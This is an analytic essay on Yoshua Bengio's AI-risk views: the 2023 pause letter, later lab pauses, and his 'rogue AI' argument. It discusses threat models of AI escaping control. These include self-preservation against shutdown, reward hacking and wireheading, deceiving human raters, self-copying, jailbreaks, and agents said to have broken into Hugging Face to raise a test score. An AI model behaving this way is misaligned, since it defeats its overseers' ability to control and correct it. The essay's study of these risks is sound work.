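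A wish to promote the technology giants does not explain Bengio's warnings well, though some critics thought that talk of doom gave those companies free publicity, as Mannie reported. Such talk made their products sound powerful, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement too. Bengio told TIME that he had stayed in academia because he wanted "to be free in what I do". He did have ties to industry. Pringle notes that he had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM, he had co-founded Element AI, and in 2024 ACM ByteCast introduced him as an adviser to two drug-discovery companies. But these ties gave him no obvious stake in exaggerating the danger of chatbots, and he wanted governments to register and audit the companies that built them, which would have cost those companies money.

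The industry's enthusiasm did affect his forecast in another way. He argued in the FAQ that researchers might overcome the remaining obstacles quickly, and one of his main reasons was the "massive financial resources" going into AI. Investors were spending that money because ChatGPT had impressed them too.

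## The letter asking for a six-month pause, March and April 2023

Bengio first acted publicly on his new forecast by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute had also organised the 2015 open letter and the Asilomar meeting. It dated this letter 22 March and released it a week later, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, helped lead the effort. Bengio was listed first among the signatories, above Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The early signatories included a few people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft but nobody from OpenAI, according to IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*.

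The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

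The signatories argued mainly that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

The letter asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. These are different fears. The notes cite both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that escape human control, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of language models. Admirers of the two works seldom agree. A signatory could share one fear and doubt the rest,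 which probably attracted more signatures but makes it hard to tell from a signature what someone believed.

The signatories described the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race, and noted that society had already held back human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. They did not ask anyone to switch off GPT-4, stop AI research in general or give up larger models permanently. They did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain what should happen if nobody had found a protocol that made such systems safe after six months, though asking for "at least" six months left room for a longer pause.

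### What Bengio feared in April

At a press conference after the letter's release, Bengio conceded that society would need longer than six months to work out how to deal with the risks, but said "we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

Bengio gave his reasons at more length in the April post, mostly as answers to questions. He probably would not have signed a year earlier, but machines could now hold a conversation and pass for human. He feared that people would use this ability to manipulate public opinion, especially with disinformation. He also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He wrote that this would be the opposite of democracy, which means power to the people. He thought it would also upset international security and damage markets, which need competition.

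Bengio argued that the companies were racing because, since ChatGPT, the less cautious ones could get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that would bind everyone equally. His point about incentives is a better argument for a general pause than anything in the letter, because it explains why a careful company would not pause alone.

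Loss of control is a minor topic in the post. Bengio wrote that nobody could guarantee that dangerous autonomous systems would not appear in the foreseeable future. He considered systems that do harm despite their programmers' objectives a longer-term risk, harder to predict than disinformation, and thought researchers should study both. On whether the letter was alarmist, he pointed out that it did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, which "would be technically wrong". But he described what malicious or careless people could do with these tools and their successors in the coming years as likely and "very dangerous".

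One of his imaginary questioners asked whether fears about AI were science fiction, a phrase Bengio had used in 2018. He replied that a body of research already documented harms such as discrimination and autonomous drones that can kill. But he had campaigned against these harms for years, and hardly anyone dismisses them as science fiction. He did not say whether he still considered the fear of machines escaping control to be science fiction.

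Bengio also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our moral priorities, which many people who worried about extinction held. He had an imaginary questioner ask why he had signed alongside people whose politics he opposed. He answered that signing a letter on one subject did not commit him to the other signatories' opinions, and that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written. He proposed weighing each risk by its size and probability. Because risks further in the future are less certain, he did not want them to draw attention away from the suffering of people alive today.

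This reasoning left room for Bengio to rank loss of control higher later. If the danger was 5 to 20 years away, as he would write that summer, it threatened people already alive, and his own rule gave it a great deal of weight. He could therefore put extinction near the top of his list without becoming a longtermist, but in April he had not yet fully applied his new forecast to that ranking.

Bengio wrote that the world had succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. This is a generous reading of nuclear history, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and more countries have built the bomb since. On Bengio's forecast, the world might not have 23 years. Tegmark made a more practical case for the comparison in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter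 reflects on its impact*. He said governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, and could control AI chips in a similar way because few companies make them and the data centers that house them are visible from space.

Bengio's emphasis was shifting by the middle of May. He told the Financial Times that he saw danger "to political systems, to democracy, to the very nature of truth", much as he had written in April, but he added that people risked losing control of more advanced AI within the decade (Bove, 2023, *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens*). Later that month he devoted an essay to loss of control.

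### Objections to a pause

LeCun's name had briefly appeared among the signatories by mistake. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he tweeted, though he later deleted the tweet. In April he and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". LeCun said a delay in research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", VentureBeat reported. He was happy for governments to regulate products, but thought regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. The two men also argued that a pause would itself do harm, because better models would help many people.

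LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Bengio had thought much the same in 2022, when he expected human-level AI to look quite different from current systems. Ng thought human-level AI might take another 30 to 50 years and could not see how a six-month pause would help. His objection was reasonable if his estimate was right, since six months is 1% of 50 years, but it is 10% of five years, the short end of Bengio's range.

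Both men thought society should correct a technology when harm appears, as LeCun had argued in 2019. He now said that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial of it did real damage. Bengio's point that laws are slow counts against this approach, since companies might build something much more dangerous before governments have dealt with the last model.

Hinton's absence from the list is more surprising, since he had become as worried as Bengio. According to a New York Times article quoted in the forum thread *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, he said he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. But he still opposed a pause after he resigned. Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that in early May Hinton called it "utterly unrealistic" and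 said that if the United States stopped, China would not. He wanted developers to continue and to put comparable resources into safety.

Hinton said early in 2024 that slowing down was not feasible and "not the main point". The main point was to work out how to make the machines benevolent. He cited OpenAI, where in his view people had tried to put safety first and "profits still won", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. Loyalty to Google may explain his silence in March, but given these views he probably would not have signed anyway. Tegmark thought that lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He told Albergotti that the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had on its own, and that it did not want one of them to build a machine that could overthrow it.

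Scott Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* asked for a coherent reason to pause. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI to work on safety, did not find extreme caution about AI absurd. He said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. But he asked the signatories whether their reasons would also have applied to the printing press, radio or the internet, and why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. He also asked how anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume, and whether the signatories had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week before.

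The last of these hardly applies to Bengio, who had been growing steadily more impressed since December. It applies better to Gary Marcus, who had also signed. Bengio had admitted that six months would not be enough, and he offered no test for when to resume.

The question about the printing press is the hardest for Bengio to answer. He pointed out that society regulates chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars, but regulators did not halt those industries while they wrote the rules. The fears he put first in April, propaganda and concentrated power, apply to radio almost as well as to chatbots. Aaronson said that anyone who relied on such fears should openly say that the world should have paused radio to prevent the rise of Hitler. AI differs from these earlier technologies in that machines might become more capable than people and escape human control. Bengio believed this was possible, but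 he gave it too little emphasis in the April post to answer Aaronson's question.

Aaronson did not share Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, but thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky had argued for some two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The day the letter came out, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He had refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He wanted governments to shut down the training of large models until somebody solved alignment, and to enforce the ban with military strikes on data centres if necessary.

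Bengio agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was too short, but drew a different conclusion. He compared the pause to efforts against climate change, which he considered late and insufficient but still worth making, because every step in the right direction reduces later damage. He wrote that it was worth starting a discussion that included the whole of society, "even if the hope is slim" that the technology giants would listen.

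### What followed the letter

No laboratory paused in 2023. Musk had not expected anyone to agree to a pause, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023), published in June, and in July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause either. His main aim had been to let people voice their anxiety without being branded Luddites. He credited the letter with Senate hearings and cited a new poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Tegmark was hardly a neutral judge, and ChatGPT would probably have led to hearings without the letter. But this account of the letter's purpose was not an excuse invented afterwards, because Bengio had said much the same in April, describing it as a way to start a debate.

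In October 2025 Bengio signed a stronger demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute released it on the 22nd, and it soon had almost 65,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Bengio among the first signatories. They asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement addresses two of Aaronson's complaints by replacing the arbitrary six months with a condition for resuming. Bengio added that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Hinton also signed, although he had dismissed a pause as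 unrealistic two years earlier.

AI companies began to slow down in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,100 people had signed a petition on "pacing the frontier" that circulated among laboratory staff that July. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

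OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it continued with smaller ones. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its coming model Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, which was closer to what LeCun recommended in 2023 than to what Bengio recommended.

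Anthropic's delay was more precautionary. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, so investors do not seem to have thought the delay would cost it much.

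These pauses are much more limited than the one proposed in the letter Bengio signed in 2023. Each company acted alone, for weeks rather than months, and stopped only part of its training. Each decided for itself when it was safe to continue, whereas the letter called for independent experts and a pause that outsiders could verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about some earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

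In June, Anthropic had itself proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, which was closer to what the letter asked for. It was loosely modelled on the treaties over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not believe the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". In his November essay, Amodei also asked for rules against training models past certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up.

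Renewed calls for a pause have met the same objections as before. David Krueger, Bengio's former student, thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that slowing down is not enough. He has called human extinction "just a matter of time" without something stronger, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection is serious for any pause that outsiders can verify, but how much surveillance is needed depends on whether dangerous models still require the huge, visible data centres that Tegmark had in mind.

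In September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown and won support from OpenAI, Google and Musk, Bengio welcomed the shift and said that governments might be approaching a turning point on regulation, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). He still compared the rules he wanted with nuclear arms controls. But he now said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and named autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

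## The essay on how rogue AIs could arise, May 2023

Bengio first explained in full why he feared autonomous agents in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay he posted on 22 May 2023. In April he had mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a longer-term risk. The May essay was entirely about that risk and was structured almost like a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims, and with objections that he tried to answer. He acknowledged that AI scientists disagreed profoundly about the danger, and that it was unclear how such a catastrophe could happen. He hoped a more precise argument would help people imagine it concretely and design policies against it. Hinton and David Krueger were among those who commented on the draft.

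### Two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims

Bengio defined a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", perhaps endangering societies, the human species or the biosphere. Because the definition concerns what a system could do, an AI can meet it without ever harming anyone.

He also defined an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals" and can act on them. These may be subgoals of something a person asked for. For example, if a company tells a machine to increase sales, the machine has to work out the steps, and so it forms goals that nobody gave it. Bengio thought an entity whose main goal was to survive and reproduce would be fully autonomous, and he considered this the most dangerous case.

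| Step | What Bengio asserted | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines | Biology, and the view that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on |
| Hypothesis 2 | A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people | The advantages computers have in copying, bandwidth and memory |
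| Claim 1 | People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and pursues goals | Both hypotheses, plus existing methods for training goal-directed systems |
| Claim 2 | Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it avoids harming humanity | The two definitions |
| Claim 3 | People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2, plus the difficulty of alignment |

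He used "superintelligent" to mean smarter than humans in every area. He wrote that scientists generally agree on Hypothesis 1, and that anyone who rejects it must either believe intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or give up computational functionalism, the view that intelligence, and even consciousness, comes down to computations that could run on any suitable hardware. Bengio didn't need to include consciousness, which many philosophers doubt a computer could have, because his argument requires only a machine that plans well. A more serious weakness is that the brain shows only that matter can be intelligent, not how long people will need to build an intelligent machine or whether they will succeed.

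Claim 1 also requires that people can give a machine goals, which they had done for years with reinforcement learning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the essay for a general audience, gave examples of systems that win board games and others that cool data centres. Bengio expected that people would soon state goals in ordinary language, as they already did with chatbots, so almost anyone could give a machine a malicious one.

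Claim 2 follows almost directly from the definitions, but it sets a very high standard. Any superintelligent agent counts as potentially rogue unless its alignment is good enough to "guarantee" that it avoids harm. At Asilomar in 2017, Bengio had accepted "we'll do our best", but by May 2023 he no longer thought that was enough.

### Why a digital mind might outgrow a biological one

Hypothesis 2 explains why Bengio did not expect machines to stop at the human level. Hinton gave the fullest version of the idea three days after the essay appeared, in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". According to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he began by noting that digital computers can run exactly the same program on physically different machines. This takes a lot of energy and precisely made chips, but it makes the knowledge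 independent of any particular machine.

A brain is closer to what Hinton called analog hardware, which uses far less power because it exploits the quirks of its own components. Hinton called such computation "mortal" because what the hardware learns is useful only to those components and dies with them. The hardware can pass on some of its knowledge first, but only if a younger system learns to mimic its outputs, a process Hinton described as slow and painful.

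Digital networks have a faster way to share what they learn. An operator can give different data to each of a thousand identical copies of a network. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change. The operator then averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies, so every copy learns from all the data. Bengio pointed out that companies already trained very large networks in roughly this way. Memory and bandwidth also let a language model process most of the internet, which no human could read in a lifetime.

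In his August essay, Bengio compared this with human speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) describes the study that produced this figure. Researchers recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which depends on how hard the syllable is to predict from the one before. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, but people speak the denser languages more slowly, so all the languages convey about 39 bits per second.

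A network with a trillion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years to recite them, while a 100-gigabit link between two computers would transfer them in under three minutes. In a later talk, Hinton said digital copies were "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

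The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a bit of speech can have more effect than a bit of network data. If someone tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed, those few words change the driver's whole route, because the driver already knows about roads and bridges. Most of the numbers that two networks exchange have very little effect. The advantage is also more in how much a system can know than in how well it thinks. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had read far more than any person but still made reasoning mistakes that a child could spot.

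Bengio acknowledged that brains have advantages too. Evolution gave them inductive biases, built-in tricks of structure and learning that AI lacked at the time. Some of his own research aimed to find and copy these tricks. But he noted that a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors uses on the order of a million watts, roughly 80,000 times as much. He thought having so little power available might have limited the designs evolution could try.

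Hypothesis 2 is therefore plausible, but only for a computer that already learns as well as a person. A machine that needs the whole internet to learn what a teenager learns from far less data does not meet that condition. Once a machine does meet it, Hinton's argument makes it hard to see why progress would stop there.

### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT made it less reassuring that the chatbots of 2023 only answered questions and had, in Bengio's words, "little or no agency". Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer, released it on 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter came out. The project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that chains together a language model's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

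A user typed in a goal, such as researching a market, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break it into smaller tasks and choose an action. The program carried out the action, such as searching the web or changing a file, then prompted GPT-4 with the result to choose the next one. It repeated this loop without the user having to write each instruction.

Auto-GPT was poor at long-term planning and repeated its mistakes. Somebody soon used it to make Chaos-GPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. Chaos-GPT planned to look for the most destructive weapons but made no progress. In his June FAQ, Bengio called this a joke "for now" and asked what would happen in 5 or 10 years.

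Auto-GPT mattered to Bengio because a small program outside the model got GPT-4 to pursue goals without retraining. So a company could not make a model permanently safe by training it only to answer questions, because any user could write a loop that asked it what to do next and carried out the answer. This also made Claim 1 easier to believe, since turning a capable chatbot into an agent no longer looked like a separate research problem.

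A sceptic could reasonably draw the opposite lesson from Auto-GPT's failures. It was easy to give GPT-4 a goal, but it lacked the competence to stay on course through a long task, and that might have turned out to be a much harder problem. In May 2023 nobody could be sure that better models would solve it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that they largely had.

### Genocidal humans

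Claim 3 does not specify who would build a rogue AI or why, so Bengio described several ways one could arise. He thought the fastest was for someone to build one on purpose. Hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychotic episodes already lead some people to violence, but these people are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on a large scale. If the method for building a superintelligent agent became public and the hardware became cheap, they would have the means. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of money and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time.

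As evidence, Bengio pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid racist, insulting and violent speech, but within a few months users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that got around the training. A hacker would not need a jailbreak for an open-source model, because anyone who runs the model can write its basic instructions. In the June FAQ, Bengio explained that the danger of a technology grows with its power, its autonomy and the number of people who can use it, and that all three were increasing for AI.

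If a million people have access to such a system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ordering it to commit mass murder, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If only a thousand people have access, it falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bengio cared so much about access, and why he was not reassured by the fact that most people are decent.

This route requires no misalignment in the usual sense, because the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Bengio still counts such an AI as rogue because his definition is based on harm to humanity, not disobedience. Success in making AI follow orders would make this route easier. Closing it off would require AI that is aligned with humanity's interests and refuses some of its owner's orders.

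Bengio thought this danger alone justified massive investment in policy and research. It is the easiest of his routes to rogue AI to believe because it assumes nothing strange about machines. It does assume that the attacker's system could overcome everyone else's defences, but Bengio barely discusses that assumption in the essay.

### Instrumental goals

People could also create a rogue AI without meaning to. Bengio admitted that this process was less well understood than the way a person turns to violence. An agent with an innocent task might adopt an instrumental goal that causes massive harm, even if people instruct it to avoid harm. He imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle and they have not made clear what counts as harm.

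The climate example is not a good one. In Claim 2, Bengio had assumed a machine with enough emotional intelligence to influence and even control people. Such a machine would surely know that people who want a stable climate also want to stay alive. He dealt with the problem better in the June FAQ, where he wrote that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. He argued that when developers use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on the approval of human raters, the chatbots learn to please and convince the raters, perhaps by deceiving them.

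His other examples do not depend on a misunderstanding. A machine might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure because more computing power would help with its task. Researchers call such goals "convergent" because they help with nearly any other goal. In the FAQ he listed self-preservation, power and knowledge among them. Russell's coffee robot, which Bengio had discussed with LeCun in 2019, disables the person who might switch it off because it needs to stay on to complete its task. A machine could do these things without hating anyone. Bengio also borrowed Russell's comparison with gorillas, which humans are driving to extinction as a side effect of pursuing goals such as profit.

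Still, an agent will not necessarily seek power without limit just because power is useful for its goal. A system asked to book a flight gains almost nothing from seizing a data centre, and it risks getting caught. The argument that it will is much stronger when the goal is open-ended and there are rivals, because then a little more power is always worth having. For his examples of who might build such systems, Bengio accordingly chose armies that want an advantage in cyberwar and companies "competing ferociously for market share", both of which would get better results from agents with more autonomy.

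### Wireheading and the example of corporations

"Wireheading" takes its name from experiments in which researchers ran a wire into an animal's brain and let the animal press a lever to give itself pleasure. The animal soon did nothing else and eventually starved to death. Bengio compared this to following the letter of a law but not its spirit. Evolution "programmed" animals to seek pleasure because, in the wild, pleasure usually goes with survival and reproduction. An animal with a lever, or a person with a drug addiction, gets the pleasure without the usual benefit to survival or reproduction.

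An AI that learns from rewards might find a similar shortcut, for instance by breaking into the computer that records its score. Bengio thought its main goal might then be to do anything to keep the reward coming, and that other instructions, including rules against harming people, could become insignificant in comparison.

An AI that could give itself a perfect score might do only that and harm no one, just as the animal with the lever was a danger only to itself. Bengio's conclusion requires a system that plans ahead, so that it values future as well as present reward and treats the people who might repair the fault as a threat. The system must also pursue reward for its own sake. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, but the trained system may not care about the reward itself. Both conditions are possible, but neither follows from the experiments on animals.

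Bengio's next analogy, with corporations, is closer to the danger he had in mind. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services without doing harm. That is hard to specify, so society tells them to maximise profit within the law. This works reasonably well, but companies find loopholes. They form monopolies, pollute, and sometimes pay a fine because it costs less than obeying the law. He compared lobbying to wireheading, since a company that changes the law in its favour has tampered with its objective. At the extreme, he wrote, an organisation puts its survival above the law and becomes criminal.

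The analogy with corporations shows that an entity can do serious harm without any survival instinct or wish to dominate, because it pursues a measurable substitute for what people want. It also supports Bengio's point that power amplifies misalignment. A small firm that dislikes a regulation usually has to comply, while a very large one may get it repealed. Similarly, a slight mismatch between an AI's objective and human welfare might matter little until the AI becomes powerful.

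But corporations also provide some reassurance. They have existed for centuries, some are far more capable than any single person, and they have not destroyed humanity. Bengio himself noted that monopolies and pollution do their damage "until" governments pass proper laws, which matches LeCun's view that society copes with technology by correcting harms as they appear. A company depends on customers, on courts to enforce its contracts, and on employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. These dependencies do much to keep it under control.

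Bengio anticipated some of this. He asked readers to imagine AI systems that are smarter than the largest corporations and can act without humans to carry out their decisions. Such a system would have few of the dependencies that restrain a company. But nobody has experience of a corporation without people in it, so the analogy doesn't support the most frightening part of his conclusion. The analogy is good evidence that misaligned objectives cause harm and that more power makes the harm worse. To get from serious harm to catastrophe, Bengio has to rely on Hypothesis 2 and the machines' autonomy.

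### Competition among builders

In the last route Bengio described, a rogue AI could emerge without malicious intent or a single disastrous mistake. Thousands or millions of engineers and hackers constantly make small changes to AI programs and prompts. Companies and armies keep the versions that perform best, and others copy them. He thought this process would work like evolution and favour more autonomous systems, because a system that can act can also gather information, learn faster and deceive people more effectively. If one of these systems then discovered wireheading without anyone noticing, and its own survival became its dominant goal, it would be a rogue AI.

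Bengio cited *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In its newsletter, the centre argued more starkly than Bengio did that AI systems that spread themselves successfully will become more numerous, and that evolution will therefore favour selfish ones. In Bengio's version, people do most of the selecting, at least at first.

That difference matters because people can select for obedience. Farmers bred wolves' descendants to herd sheep, and companies have good reason to drop an AI product that ignores its customers. But buyers can reward only what they notice. If they compare products by results and seldom check how an agent got them, the market will favour systems that seem obedient over systems that are. LeCun and Zador had argued in 2019 that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Bengio's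 reply, that competition had already begun a kind of selection, partly answers them.

Bengio also worried that some researchers would skip the evolutionary process and deliberately build a survival instinct into machines. Many were attracted to the idea of humanlike machines with emotions, faces and even consciousness. Every animal has a strong survival instinct, which did no great damage while no single animal had massive destructive power. Bengio thought researchers should avoid giving that instinct to a superintelligent machine, so such machines "should not be like us at all".

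### From "could be built" to "likely"

In Claim 3, Bengio asserted only that people could build a system capable of catastrophic harm. He twice raised the objection that "could" does not mean "will", and both times he agreed. Yet a few lines later, discussing the discovery of a recipe for rogue AI, he wrote that "it is only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 doesn't support that, because it concerns what people could do once they know the principles of superintelligence, not whether they will ever learn them. His confidence that they would came from his new forecast.

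Getting from "possible" to "likely" requires several further assumptions. Researchers must discover the principles soon enough to matter. Somebody must then use them to build an agent, not just a system that answers questions. The agent's goals must actually conflict with human welfare, whereas Claim 2 requires only that nobody can guarantee they won't. The conflict must end in catastrophe, not a lesser accident. Finally, the agent must defeat the people, and perhaps the other AI systems, that try to stop it.

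Bengio made a good case that somebody would build the agent. Companies and armies have strong reasons to do so, and Auto-GPT showed how little effort it takes. He was less convincing about how bad the result would be, and he admitted that the severity of the harm from misalignment "remains unknown". He responded by asking whether people should take that chance. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it gives no further reason to think the catastrophe is likely.

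Bengio explained how a machine without a body could hurt people. It might exploit weaknesses in computer security, or use language to manipulate people's emotions and beliefs. He added in the FAQ that it could pay people to act for it, and that organised criminals might carry out a well-paid job without knowing that their client was a machine. People might fail to switch it off because it gained power too quickly or too quietly, because it copied itself to other computers, or because some people depended on its services so heavily that they would resist. These are reasons to doubt that existing defences are adequate. But he did not compare the attacker's advantages with the defender's, and without that comparison nobody can say how likely an attack is to succeed.

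Much of the argument, including Claim 3 and the dangers from instrumental goals and wireheading, also depends on the premise that alignment remains unsolved. Bengio argued that more than two decades of work on AI safety had shown alignment to be difficult. That record is less discouraging than it sounds, because the field was tiny for most of that time and the systems that worried researchers did not exist. The jailbreaks are better evidence, since OpenAI had tried hard to control a real product and users got around those controls within months. But they mainly showed that users can misuse a model, and they are much weaker evidence about whether a model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

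Bengio's limited claim requires only that someone could build superintelligence before solving alignment, which is hard to deny. To show that catastrophe is likely, he would need to show that alignment will probably fail, and he did not try. He also pointed out that even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI, somebody would have to make sure that everyone used the safe design. A malicious person would ignore it, and a careless company might do so to save time. This part of his argument holds up well because it requires only one builder who breaks the rules.

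### Remedies

Bengio had proposed a technical remedy in *AI Scientists* on 7 May, two weeks before the essay. He suggested building AI modelled on an ideal scientist who never does an experiment. It would study data, propose theories to explain the data, and estimate how probable each theory is. People could ask it about diseases or the climate, and they alone would decide what to do with the answers. Because the system would have no goals and take no actions, he argued, its builders could avoid the alignment problem. He wanted governments to ban powerful systems that act in the world, which he called "executives", unless somebody proved them safe. But he admitted in the June FAQ that it would not be hard to write a "wrapper", a program that asks such a system how to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. He said this was "exactly what Auto-GPT did" with ChatGPT. He later revised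 *AI Scientists* to take account of this. In the new version, the network that proposes theories trains a second network to answer questions, which he called the "AI Agent" because an answer to "how do I achieve this?" can direct action. He also proposed to block any action whose estimated probability of causing major harm was above a tiny threshold. Even if the design protected people from a machine's own goals, a user could still remove this check.

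Since the design alone would not be enough, Bengio also wanted laws. In the May essay he wrote that a ban on giving autonomy and agency to powerful AI systems, for example those beyond the abilities of GPT-4, "would be a good start". Unlike the pause proposed in the open letter, the ban would have let laboratories train more powerful models, provided that nobody turned them into agents. It targeted the danger he described more directly and left people free to use AI in medicine and climate research. It would also be harder to enforce, because training a large model requires a data centre that inspectors can find, while anyone with access to the finished model can write a program like Auto-GPT at home.

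Bengio also wanted international treaties, and thought rivals such as the United States, China and Russia might agree to them because a rogue AI would threaten people of every nationality. He compared this to the fear of nuclear war, which probably led the Americans and the Soviets to negotiate. The comparison works only if governments believe in the danger. Everybody could see what a nuclear bomb did, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI may think a treaty would make it lose the race.

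The essay's most ambitious proposals concern society. To reduce the number of people who might want to commit mass murder, Bengio proposed food and health care for everyone on Earth, much less wealth inequality, worldwide mental health care, and schools that teach compassion and critical thinking. He wanted to end war completely, ban killer robots, and rely less on weapons in policing. Because competition for profit encourages careless design, he suggested that AI systems might one day help design an economy that depends less on such competition.

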